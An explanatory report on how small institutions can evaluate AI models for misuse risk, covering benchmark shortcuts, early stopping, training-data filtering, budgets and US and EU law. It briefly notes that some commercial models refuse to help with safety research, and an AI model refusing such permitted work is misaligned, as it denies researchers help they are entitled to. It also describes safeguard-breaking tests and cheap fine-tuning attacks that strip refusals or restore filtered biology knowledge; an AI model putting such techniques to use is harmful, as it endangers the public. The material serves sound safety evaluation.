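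DeepSeek, by contrast, released the weights of V4 Pro months before it published its first safety policy. It may have tested the model privately, but outsiders had little to judge it by. Ubicloud, a cloud-computing company, found almost no dedicated independent safety studies of open-weight models and ran its own on V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, with Claude Opus 4.8 for comparison. Claude's safeguards resisted attacks much better. The open models' visible answers sometimes looked safe while their written reasoning contained the forbidden material, so a tester who checked only the answers would have missed it.

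Ubicloud's study shows that a company with no special standing can find a fault in a well-known model after its release. The study tested how well safeguards hold, but not how much harm someone could do once they are removed. Measuring that requires dangerous tasks, experts and money.

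## How a small institution can carry out a study

A small institution can't copy the studies of the largest developers, but it can find out cheaply which risks need close testing and spend its money there. A sensible order is:

1. Compare the model, one risk at a time, with the strongest model that people can already download.
2. If it is clearly weaker on every risk, write a short study and stop there.
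3. Otherwise, run shared tests on the remaining risks, and concentrate on those where the results are uncertain.
4. Look for a partner with the expertise or restricted tests that the institution lacks.
5. Keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data.
6. Release the model in stages, with written conditions for stopping.
7. Publish the results, including what the tests did not cover.

Filtering the data has to happen before training, so a group should plan the whole study before it builds the model.

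### Comparing the model with what people can download

Suppose a university group has trained a model that writes software and answers biology questions. In this invented example, the model solves 12% of a set of hacking exercises, while the strongest downloadable model solves 45%. On questions about dangerous biology, the group's model scores 61% and the downloadable model 63%. The hacking gap is large enough for the group to cover in a page or two, but the two-point gap in biology could be chance. A score near 60% is uncertain by about 10 points either way on 100 questions, and by nearly 3 on all 1,273 questions of WMDP-Bio, a public set about biology relevant to weapons.

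The group should give both models the same tools and token budget, and if it plans to publish the weights, it should test both without their refusal training. The right comparison depends on the field, so a group studying a protein-design model should compare it with the best downloadable protein-design model rather than a chatbot.

A group can copy much of the procedure from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a free template based mainly on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The template allows lighter testing of a risk when a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the developer must find no new way the model could cause harm, no higher score on relevant tests, and no other change likely to raise the risk. The developer must fully assess any risk for which it can't show that these conditions are met.

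A downloadable model qualifies as a reference only if it was on the market before 10 July 2025 or has passed a full assessment under the EU code. The group must also know enough about its design and training, and have no reason to think it poses an unacceptable risk. If a new model is weaker than a downloadable model that fails these conditions, that shows only that releasing it adds little risk. The short study should say this, and note that small additions can accumulate. METR added in a November 2025 revision that it did not believe the template was state of the art or reduced risks to acceptable levels, so following it proves little by itself.

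### Shared tests and other help

| Need | Where a small institution can find it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tests | Cybench and CVE-Bench, both public | Models may have seen the solutions in training |
| Biology tests | WMDP-Bio, LAB-Bench, BioLP-bench, the Virology Capabilities Test | Written answers say little about laboratory skill |
| Testing software | Inspect, AISI's free framework | Someone has to set up the tasks safely |
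| Restricted material | The papers behind WMDP-Bio, which researchers can apply to use | It covers only harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge |
| Earlier results | Every Eval Ever, a shared format and collection | Settings must match for a fair comparison |
| Computing and staff | Cloud companies, public supercomputers, fellowships | Support usually goes to research projects, not routine releases |

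METR's template lists most of these tests but warns that there is no clear rule for converting a score into a capacity for real harm. The group therefore needs to interpret its scores using the threat model it wrote at the start.

### Cheaper tests and what they miss

According to Hugging Face, researchers cut the computing needed for the HELM tests by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept nearly the same ranking of models. Most models give the same answer to most questions, so only a few questions affect the ranking. Agent tests can be reduced only by a factor of 2 to 3.5, because they have fewer tasks to drop and each task takes many steps.

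Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied the idea to six sets of safety questions, including WMDP-Bio. They estimated a safety level θ for each model, and for each question a difficulty *b* and a sharpness *a*, which measures how well the question separates safer models from less safe ones. The chance of a safe answer is then

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

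A question provides *a*²*P*(1 − *P*) of information about the model, where *P* is the model's probability of passing the question and *a* measures how sharply the question distinguishes between models. For a given *a*, a question is therefore most useful when *P* is 50%. Picking the most informative questions reduced the number needed by at least 80% on every question set where a close match to the full ranking was possible, and by 99.9% on AIR-Bench 2024.

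This is risky in a misuse study because the same formula gives little weight to rare answers. If a model gives a dangerous answer 1% of the time, *P*(1 − *P*) is about 0.01, compared with 0.25 when *P* is 0.5. The method therefore gives that question about a twenty-fifth of the value of an equally sharp question that splits the models evenly, although the rare answer may be what the developer needs to find. When they built fixed subsets, Spagliardi and colleagues also discarded questions on which nearly all models agreed, which would exclude a question about weapons that no earlier model could answer. AIR-Bench has 5,694 prompts in 314 categories of risk, so a 99.9% reduction would leave about six prompts and more than 300 untested categories.

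Three models rank the same whether they score 5%, 10% and 15% or 25%, 30% and 35%, but a developer that releases only models scoring below 20% could release all three in the first case and none in the second. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) found that shortened agent tests predicted rankings well but scores much less well. When agents ran inside software that was new to the method, it predicted 65% of the variation in scores, down from 90%. This weakness matters for misuse studies because attackers build their own software around a model.

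*MemRiskBench* (Jiang, Yuan and Li, 2026) tested whether five small models misused stored information, for instance by revealing one user's data to another. One way of choosing 24 of the 120 tests ranked the models almost as the full set did, with a correlation of 0.96, but identified only one of the two riskiest models. A selection designed to catch risky models identified both. Five small models are too few to establish a general rule, but the result shows that a subset of tests can rank models well and still miss a dangerous one.

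A short question set is enough to show that a model scores far below the downloadable one. When the two score close together, the group should run the full set and add the hardest tasks it can get.

### Stopping early with optstop

Another way to save money is to stop repeating tests whose results are already clear. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a free tool that works with Inspect. As results come in, optstop estimates a range that probably contains the model's true success rate. It stops testing when the range is narrow enough, for example 5 percentage points wide, or when more attempts no longer narrow it. It applies these rules to single tasks and to groups of tasks.

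Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tried the tool in nine settings, mostly with 200 questions and ten attempts at each. It saved between 57% and 97% of the attempts, and average scores changed by only 0.6 points out of 100. On pass-or-fail tests, the format of most hacking exercises, it saved 59% to 84%. The nine settings were ordinary tests of subjects such as mathematics and writing, and a study with fewer questions or attempts would save less.

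A narrow range is most misleading when success is rare. If the range is 0% to 5%, the true rate could be 4%, which would give an attacker a 34% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. When estimated success falls below 1%, optstop therefore requires a range one-fifth as wide. Pilditch tested this safeguard on artificial data with a true success rate of 0.65%. The tool stopped after 120 attempts and estimated 2.7% without the safeguard, but continued to 910 attempts and estimated 0.8% with it.

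The early estimate was too high, which errs towards caution, but at the actual success rate 120 attempts would all fail 46% of the time, compared with 0.3% for 910 attempts. Pilditch's experiment also switched the safeguard on for estimates below 10%, instead of the default 1%. An early estimate of 2.7% is above the default threshold, so the default might not have prevented the early stop. A group looking for rare dangerous successes should raise the threshold to 10% and expect to pay for the extra attempts.

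Optstop can also stop a group of tasks before the model has tried all of them. To avoid missing a type of attack, the institution can put each type in its own group. It should put the tasks in random order and first run optstop on finished results, or in a "shadow" mode that reports what it would have saved without stopping anything. The best use of the money saved is to fund longer attempts.

### EleutherAI and AISI's work on training data

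Partners can do safety research together that neither would easily do alone. EleutherAI and AISI tested whether leaving dangerous biology out of a model's training data makes its open weights safer (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, *Deep Ignorance*, 2025). O'Brien, of EleutherAI, led the filtering and training, and Casper, of AISI, led the attacks on the finished models.

The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. To build a filter for the training data, they had a language model extract 6,178 technical terms from papers related to biological threats. A small classifier then decided whether to remove each document containing at least two of the terms. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every such document, which amounted to 8.4% of the documents in the main training data. Even the full two-stage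 filter added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

| Test | Unfiltered model | Strictest filter | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology related to threats, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 25% |
| The same subject, without showing the model the options together | 36.3% | 24.4% | 25% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | Varies |

O'Brien and colleagues took their questions from WMDP-Bio but first removed those that models could guess from the answer options alone. On the original set, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. Any small institution that uses WMDP-Bio should also remove such questions, or it may overestimate what its model knows.

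O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training did. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost roughly $85 at $2.50 per processor-hour, so the cost of computing would not stop a determined attacker. The researchers think good training data is the greater obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

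The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone gave them, for example through a search tool. Adding a safeguard that disrupts a model's processing of dangerous subjects reduced this problem, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents. The tests covered only stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, and the models were weaker than others of their size. Filtering seems to work better for removing facts than for preventing behaviour such as writing abusive text.

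Later work has both strengthened and challenged the result. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a stand-in. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was only as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing, compared with about 1/30 when whole documents were removed. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression of medical knowledge during training. Recovering that knowledge took over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as after filtering alone. But in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) found that an attacker needed few resources to remove much of the apparent resistance of EleutherAI's own filtered models.

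Specialised biology models need separate evidence. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuning Evo 2 on the viral sequences missing from its training data improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities. Filtering is cheap and makes misuse harder, so a small institution should do it, but it should also test the model as if the filter might fail.

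The project's training runs used a computing contract worth $476,000. The cloud company CoreWeave donated processors for developing the filters, a British public supercomputer ran the attacks, and a fellowship partly supported O'Brien. Few university groups could repeat this, but they can reuse the code and models the partners published. As EleutherAI did for AISI, they can also offer a government institute the ability to train a model from scratch and permission to publish everything about it.

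### A worked budget

Suppose the university group wants to test hacking more thoroughly, with ten attempts at each of 50 tasks. At about $10 an attempt, the computing for all 500 attempts would cost about $5,000. In Ndzomga's data, the median price per task ranged from $0.18 to $3.26 across seven agent tests, and the most expensive configuration cost $32. At that price per attempt, the study would cost $16,000.

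If the model fails all 500 attempts, its average success rate across the tasks is probably below 0.6%. But ten failures on a single task are compatible with a true rate of up to 26% on that task, and a criminal may need only one kind of attack to work. The group can do better with the same money. If the model succeeds on its first three attempts at 30 of the tasks, the group can stop testing those tasks after 90 attempts, because one genuine success is enough. That leaves 410 attempts, or about 20 for each of the remaining 20 tasks. If all of those fail, the highest plausible rate on each task falls to 14%. Inspect supports such rules, as AISI's *Early Stopping* explains.

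The $5,000 leaves out most of the work:

| Missing item | Likely cost |
|---|---|
| The same tests on the downloadable model | Another $5,000, unless someone has published comparable results |
| Reading the test records | 125 hours, at 15 minutes for each attempt |
| A sealed test environment with live monitoring | Mostly the time of someone who knows computer security |
| New tasks whose solutions are not public | Expert time, for every task |
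| Removing the model's refusal training | Little computing, but someone who knows how to fine-tune |
| Biology, fraud and other harms | A separate test for each |

Reading the transcripts is important but easy to skip. For *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, AISI checked 6,390 transcripts for refusals and faulty tools, which can make a capable model appear to fail. For OpenAI's o1, many of the transcripts were dozens of pages long.

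AI can take over some of this labour. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 biology questions from the abstracts of scientific papers. *Automated Safety Benchmarking* (2026) describes AI agents that assemble safety tests for models that handle both images and text. The agents choose samples that provoke harmful answers, cover varied situations and reveal differences between models. A person with the right expertise still has to check the questions, especially because a test that distinguishes models well may still miss a rare danger. Some commercial models refuse to help with safety research, so a group should try a few typical requests before relying on a model.

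A group could have a model flag suspicious records, then read those and a random sample of the rest. If that meant reading 100 of the 500 records, it would take 25 hours instead of 125. The group should report how many records people read, since the model can miss suspicious records too.

### When to host the model or keep it private

The group should not publish the weights if its model matches or beats the strongest downloadable model in a dangerous area and its tests can't rule out serious harm. DeepSeek's tiers start from a similar comparison, but a small institution usually has weaker evidence, so it needs a wider safety margin.

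A group could adopt two fixed thresholds from METR's template. In biology, a model crosses the threshold if it does about as well on question sets as Claude Opus 4 or other models whose developers added safeguards as a precaution in 2025, unless better evidence, such as a laboratory trial, shows otherwise. METR's example developer would not publish the weights of such a model. In hacking, a model crosses the threshold if it succeeds half the time at challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. Users must then prove their identity before using the model's advanced hacking abilities, which in practice rules out publishing the weights.

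Hosting is safer only if the group can run it properly. For a model over the biology line, METR's example requires identity checks, monitoring, filters, and evidence that people spent thousands of hours trying to get round the safeguards and found no general way to do it. Two thousand hours is about a year's work for one person, so a group of five that also teaches and does research could hardly meet these requirements. Such a group should keep the model private or ask a larger organisation with those safeguards to host it.

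If the results are uncertain, a staged release can provide more evidence. The university group could give 20 vetted researchers hosted access for six weeks and let them request fine-tuning. It would announce in advance that the weights will stay private if anyone raises the model's biology score above that of the strongest downloadable model. It should also name the person who can stop the release and say what it will do if too few researchers take part to produce a meaningful result.

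The final report can be short, but it has to state its limits in terms readers can check. The university group might write that it made ten attempts at each of 50 public hacking tasks with a stated token budget, that staff read 100 of the 500 records, and that it tested biology only with written questions. It should add that it ran no trial with people and did not test fraud. It can also publish optstop's record of why each test stopped, and deposit its harmless results in Every Eval Ever so the next small institution doesn't have to pay for the same runs.

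## Whether small institutions should meet the same standard

Even a well-run study by a small institution will usually be less extensive than one by OpenAI or Anthropic. Whether that is acceptable depends on what "the same standard" means. It could mean the same procedure, with every developer running the same tests, finding outside evaluators and writing the same reports. It could also mean the same assurance, with every developer showing equally convincingly that a release won't lead to serious harm, using any evidence that is sufficient.

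### Procedure and assurance

The same test can give two developers very different assurance. Suppose each makes 100 attempts at a dangerous task with its model, and every attempt fails. Both results are compatible with a true success rate of 3% per attempt. One developer hosts its model and cuts off anyone who tries the task five times, so at that rate an attacker would have a 14% chance of succeeding at least once. The other publishes its weights, and an attacker who downloads them and makes 100 attempts would have a 95% chance.

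Different procedures can also give the same assurance. The university group whose model was much worse at hacking than a downloadable one could deal with that risk in a page or two. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the EU's voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's duties for such models, often calls for state-of-the-art methods but accepts a simpler method that conclusively rules out the risk. It also recommends that regulators recognise developers who achieve equal or better safety more efficiently.

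The full procedure wouldn't make sense for some models. Suppose six researchers at a university laboratory have spent $200,000 on computing to train a model that predicts how mutations change a virus, and they want to publish the weights. The model does this better than any other downloadable model, but it can't do anything else. METR's template always covers hacking, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The researchers would therefore have to check whether the model could manipulate voters, even though it can't write a sentence. That would leave them less time to find out whether it could help someone make a virus more contagious.

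### The case for one standard

Supporters of a single standard argue that harm does not depend on the developer's size. An epidemic kills as many people whether the model behind it came from a university or from Google. That is true of the virus model, but a developer's size affects how many people use its models. If one user in ten million wanted to start an epidemic, a chatbot with a billion users would have 100 such users, while a virus model with 2,000 downloads would probably have none. But someone planning an attack looks for the best tool, so a low number of downloads is weak evidence of low risk when the model is the best in its field. It is stronger evidence for a mediocre model, or for a harm like fraud that grows with the number of users.

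Small institutions also often publish weights, which nobody can take back, so the virus laboratory has to judge the risk of misuse correctly before release. This is a strong reason to demand good evidence from anyone who publishes weights, including large companies. It applies much less if the laboratory keeps the model on its own server and controls who uses it.

Supporters add that one lax developer undoes the caution of the rest. If the university laboratory publishes a model trained on the viral sequences that the Arc Institute left out of Evo 2, an attacker can download that model instead. This argument applies only to models that offer something new, as the virus model does.

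The same argument weakens the case for strict national rules. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) describes a wide range of Chinese developers whose open-weight models people use around the world. If one of them published an equally capable model, a California developer's caution would achieve little, however large the developer. The argument applies less to virus models, because fewer groups build them and one laboratory's restraint can therefore delay access to a capability for longer.

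These arguments support requiring the same level of assurance for any dangerous model that its developer can't withdraw after release, whatever the developer's size, but they don't justify requiring the laboratory to test for voter manipulation.

### The case for a lighter standard

Most small institutions' models add little risk, and full studies of all of them would waste a great deal of money, which is a good reason to let most small institutions stop after a page or two. But the virus model is riskier than most, and a blanket exemption for universities would free the laboratory from any duty just because other institutions' models are harmless. A comparison with existing tools would distinguish the low-risk models from those like the virus model in a few hours.

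Fixed costs also take up a larger share of a small institution's budget. If an adequate study costs $300,000, the laboratory would spend 1.5 times as much on it as on training, and would probably have to give up either the study or the release.

Misuse studies are expensive for a small institution, but the expense doesn't make its model any safer. Universities already accept this in biology, where the containment a laboratory needs depends on the microbe it grows rather than its budget, and a laboratory that can't afford the containment doesn't grow the microbe. High costs are therefore a reason for someone else to fund the study, or for the institution to choose a form of release that needs less evidence.

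The most serious argument against strict rules is that they would concentrate AI in a few rich companies and weaken independent research. A group of six people may stop publishing because of a new rule that a company with a legal department can handle. Outsiders such as Ubicloud have used open weights to find faults in well-known models, and the public would lose some of that scrutiny.

A strict rule might stop the virus laboratory from publishing the model's weights, but the researchers could still publish their paper and run the model for vetted virologists. Other scientists would lose the ability to retrain the model on their own data, and the laboratory would decide who could use it. But limiting how many people control a model like this is part of the rule's purpose. The argument about concentration is much stronger against rules that cover general models of ordinary ability, because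 those rules would suppress a lot of useful research to prevent little harm.

Much of the disagreement depends on how many small institutions have models like this one. If only a dozen in the world do, testing those models strictly would cost little in total. People argue for a lighter standard because most small models are harmless, but that also makes it affordable to test the exceptions properly.

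### Where the laws draw the line

Three laws set duties for developers of the most powerful models. All three base these duties on how much computing a developer used for training, and the two American laws also base them on revenue.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in December 2026 | In force | Amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027 | In force, and enforceable since August 2026 |
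| Models with the heaviest duties | General models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train | The same | General-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations, or that meet other criteria |
| Developers with the heaviest duties | Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | The same | Any size |
| Allowances for smaller developers | A basic report instead of a risk assessment | The same, plus an exemption for academic research at New York universities | Shorter reports and possible help, under the Code |

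A common estimate is that training a language model takes six operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication) per parameter for every token of text. The models that EleutherAI and AISI trained on filtered data had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens, so each took about 2.3 × 10²² operations. That is below even the 10²³ at which the EU generally starts to treat a model as general-purpose, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*.

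Legislators like thresholds based on computing power because developers know in advance roughly how much they will use. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires it to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Thresholds based on a model's abilities do worse on both counts, since nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it has been trained.

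California law requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must summarise their risk assessments, the results and the part outside evaluators played. The law does not specify which tests to run or what result should stop a release, so it mainly holds them to procedures they write themselves.

A smaller developer above the computing threshold has to publish only basic facts, such as the release date, languages, intended uses and a way to contact the developer. These could fit on half a page and need not mention misuse. The developer must also report critical safety incidents and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

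This exemption is hard to justify by cost. If a processor does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2.50 an hour, 10²⁶ operations cost about $174 million. Newer chips reduce that cost, but a developer that crosses the threshold has still spent far more than a misuse study usually costs. Revenue is also a poor measure of what a developer can afford, because a start-up can raise billions from investors before it sells much.

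The revenue threshold was partly a political compromise. According to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee, legislators narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, raising the threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropping independent audits that would have begun in 2030. The act's findings state that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, which may require more legislation.

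SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't use this exclusion to excuse dangerous answers on the grounds that a rival's chatbot gives them too. But the definition covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a gang directs a model through each step of an attack on a hospital, the attack could fall outside the definition, even though developers should study this kind of misuse.

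New York's original law defined large developers by computing, but the 2026 amendment defines them by revenue, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the governor signed the amendment on 27 March. The wording now closely follows California's, but New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days.

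The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. It doesn't specify whether publishing weights for anyone to download counts as research. California has no broad exemption of this kind, according to Mondaq. New York's civil penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply only to large developers, so smaller developers risk less by ignoring their duties.

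Both state laws may be short-lived. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a draft US Senate bill would override state AI laws.

The EU's threshold is ten times lower than the American ones, and it doesn't depend on revenue. Its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information or access to a model, or order a recall, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (EU Artificial Intelligence Act, 2025). Developers can show that they comply by following the Code or by other means. The Commission says the Code's safety chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk".

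The Code comes closest to combining equal assurance with a lighter procedure. Small companies may give less detail in their reports, to the extent their size and capacity require. They may also ask the EU's AI Office for help with outside evaluation and with monitoring after release, though the Office doesn't have to provide it. But a small company, like a large one, may release a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, with a margin of safety that reflects how uncertain its tests are. If it looks for qualified outside evaluators early and can't find any, it may continue without them, but it must account for the extra uncertainty.

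The Code decides whether a company is small by the size of the whole organisation. An amendment extended several of the Act's own allowances to somewhat larger companies, and has been in force since 27 July 2026 according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know* (2026), by the trade association ACT, puts the new limit at 750 employees and €150 million in turnover. A university with 5,000 employees would exceed that limit even if only six of them trained the model. Most of the allowances ACT describes, such as simpler technical documentation, concern "high-risk" uses of AI, which come under a different part of the Act.

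### Three developers under these rules

Suppose three small developers each plan to publish a model's weights. The virus laboratory spent its $200,000 on about 10²³ operations. A start-up with $40 million in revenue, and much more from investors, has trained a general language model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. A security company with 20 employees has fine-tuned a downloaded frontier model to break into computer systems, using 10²² operations at a cost of about $17,000.

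| Developer | California and New York | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Virus laboratory | Outside, because its model is not general | Outside, because its model is not general-purpose |
| Start-up | Basic report, honest statements and incident reports | Full duties for systemic risk, with a shorter report |
| Security company | Probably outside, because it used little computing itself | Probably outside the duties for systemic risk, for the same reason |

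The California and New York laws do not cover the virus laboratory, even though its model may be the most dangerous of the three. They apply only to models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Lowering the computing threshold would therefore not bring the virus model under either law, even if California cut its threshold to 10²² operations.

The start-up's duties depend heavily on which threshold applies. In California it could publish its weights without reporting a single misuse test. In the EU it would have to assess all four main risks, look for outside evaluators and justify its decision to the AI Office. The European Commission exempts some open-source models from certain obligations, but the Code's safety chapter applies to open-weight models too, so publishing the weights would not remove these duties.

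The security company is the least clear case. California includes the original training run when it measures the computing used to train a fine-tuned model. But it defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing to meet its threshold, and the company used a ten-thousandth of that amount. The EU can treat someone who heavily modifies a model as its provider, but this company's modification was small. Even if the original developer studied the model carefully, its study would not cover what the fine-tuning added.

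Large companies can fall outside the rules too. A company with $5 billion in revenue that trained an efficient model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would have no duties for that model under either state law.

### What could close the gaps

There are several ways to get better studies from small institutions without making all of them copy the largest developers.

| Remedy | Who would pay | What it would leave uncovered |
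|---|---|---|
| Thresholds based on ability | The developer | Dangers that nobody knows how to test, and developers who skip the first comparison |
| Public funding of tests | Taxpayers | Developers who don't apply, and fields with too few experts |
| Shared evaluators | Governments, or large developers through a levy | Models whose developers don't come forward |
| Duties on funders | Funders, through slightly larger grants | Developers with their own money |
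| Duties on hosting platforms | Platforms, and developers who prepare the paperwork | Files that people share elsewhere |

Thresholds based on ability are the only remedy in the table that addresses why the virus laboratory escapes. A law could require anyone who publishes a model in a listed field to compare it briefly with what people can already download, and to do a full study only if the model matches or beats it. The Code already uses such a comparison for its security duties, exempting a model if at least one downloadable model is more capable.

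The main difficulty is deciding what to put on the list, because biologists have not agreed which abilities would be too dangerous. A list that named every model of a virus would cover a lot of harmless work on vaccines. Like DeepSeek's tiers, the comparison would also get easier to pass over time, so the law would need a fixed baseline.

A developer that fails the short comparison then needs money for a proper study. SB 53 set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research and safety testing. The cluster would help with computing, the cheapest part of a misuse study, but the virus laboratory has a much greater need for people who can judge whether a predicted mutation is dangerous.

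Publicly funding misuse studies could be cheap if the money went only to models that need them. On the earlier assumptions, between 12 and 59 of the specialised biology models in Epoch AI's survey could help someone do serious harm. If each study cost $50,000, a made-up figure for illustration, testing them all once would cost between $0.6 million and $3 million. Testing all of the roughly 1,170 specialised models would cost about $58 million, most of it spent on harmless models.

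Small institutions could get the experts they need from a shared evaluator, which would keep a few virologists on staff and maintain a set of dangerous tasks and a sealed test environment. Split among 30 developers, the $2.9 million that LAB-Bench cost to design would come to less than $100,000 each. Capacity is a bigger problem than cost. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, so one team could do about 12 a year and would need nearly five years to evaluate 59 dangerous models.

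New York offers a model for funding such a body. Its law charges large frontier developers for the cost of running the state's oversight office, each according to its share. A similar levy could pay for studies of small institutions' models. Large developers might object, with some reason, to paying for tests of other people's models, though they also benefit if those tests prevent a careless release from discrediting the whole industry. Whoever runs the levy should set it in advance and not tie it to any particular result, so that companies can't use it to influence the evaluators.

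Evaluators can help only developers who come to them, but funders and hosting platforms can reach many of the others. A research council could ask for a page on misuse before it pays for training, while the researchers can still leave dangerous data out. A platform like Hugging Face could ask for the same page before it hosts a model in a listed field. The platform would act later than a funder, but it could reach the security company, which has no grant.

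Hosting platforms and funders could easily check that a page exists, but they would find it hard to check that it is right. A platform that hosts many thousands of models can't have an expert read every page, so it would have to concentrate on a few fields. If its process were too slow, developers would post their files elsewhere. Funders have more influence than platforms because a university group can rarely train a large model without a grant.

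Under these remedies, the virus laboratory's funder would ask, before training, how the model would compare with existing ones. Since nothing similar is available to download, a shared evaluator would test the finished model for 20 working days at public or industry expense. If the result were unclear, the laboratory would keep the weights and give vetted researchers access. It would lose about a month instead of $300,000. But a laboratory with private money that posted its weights on its own website would avoid all these steps unless the law applied to models based on what they can do.
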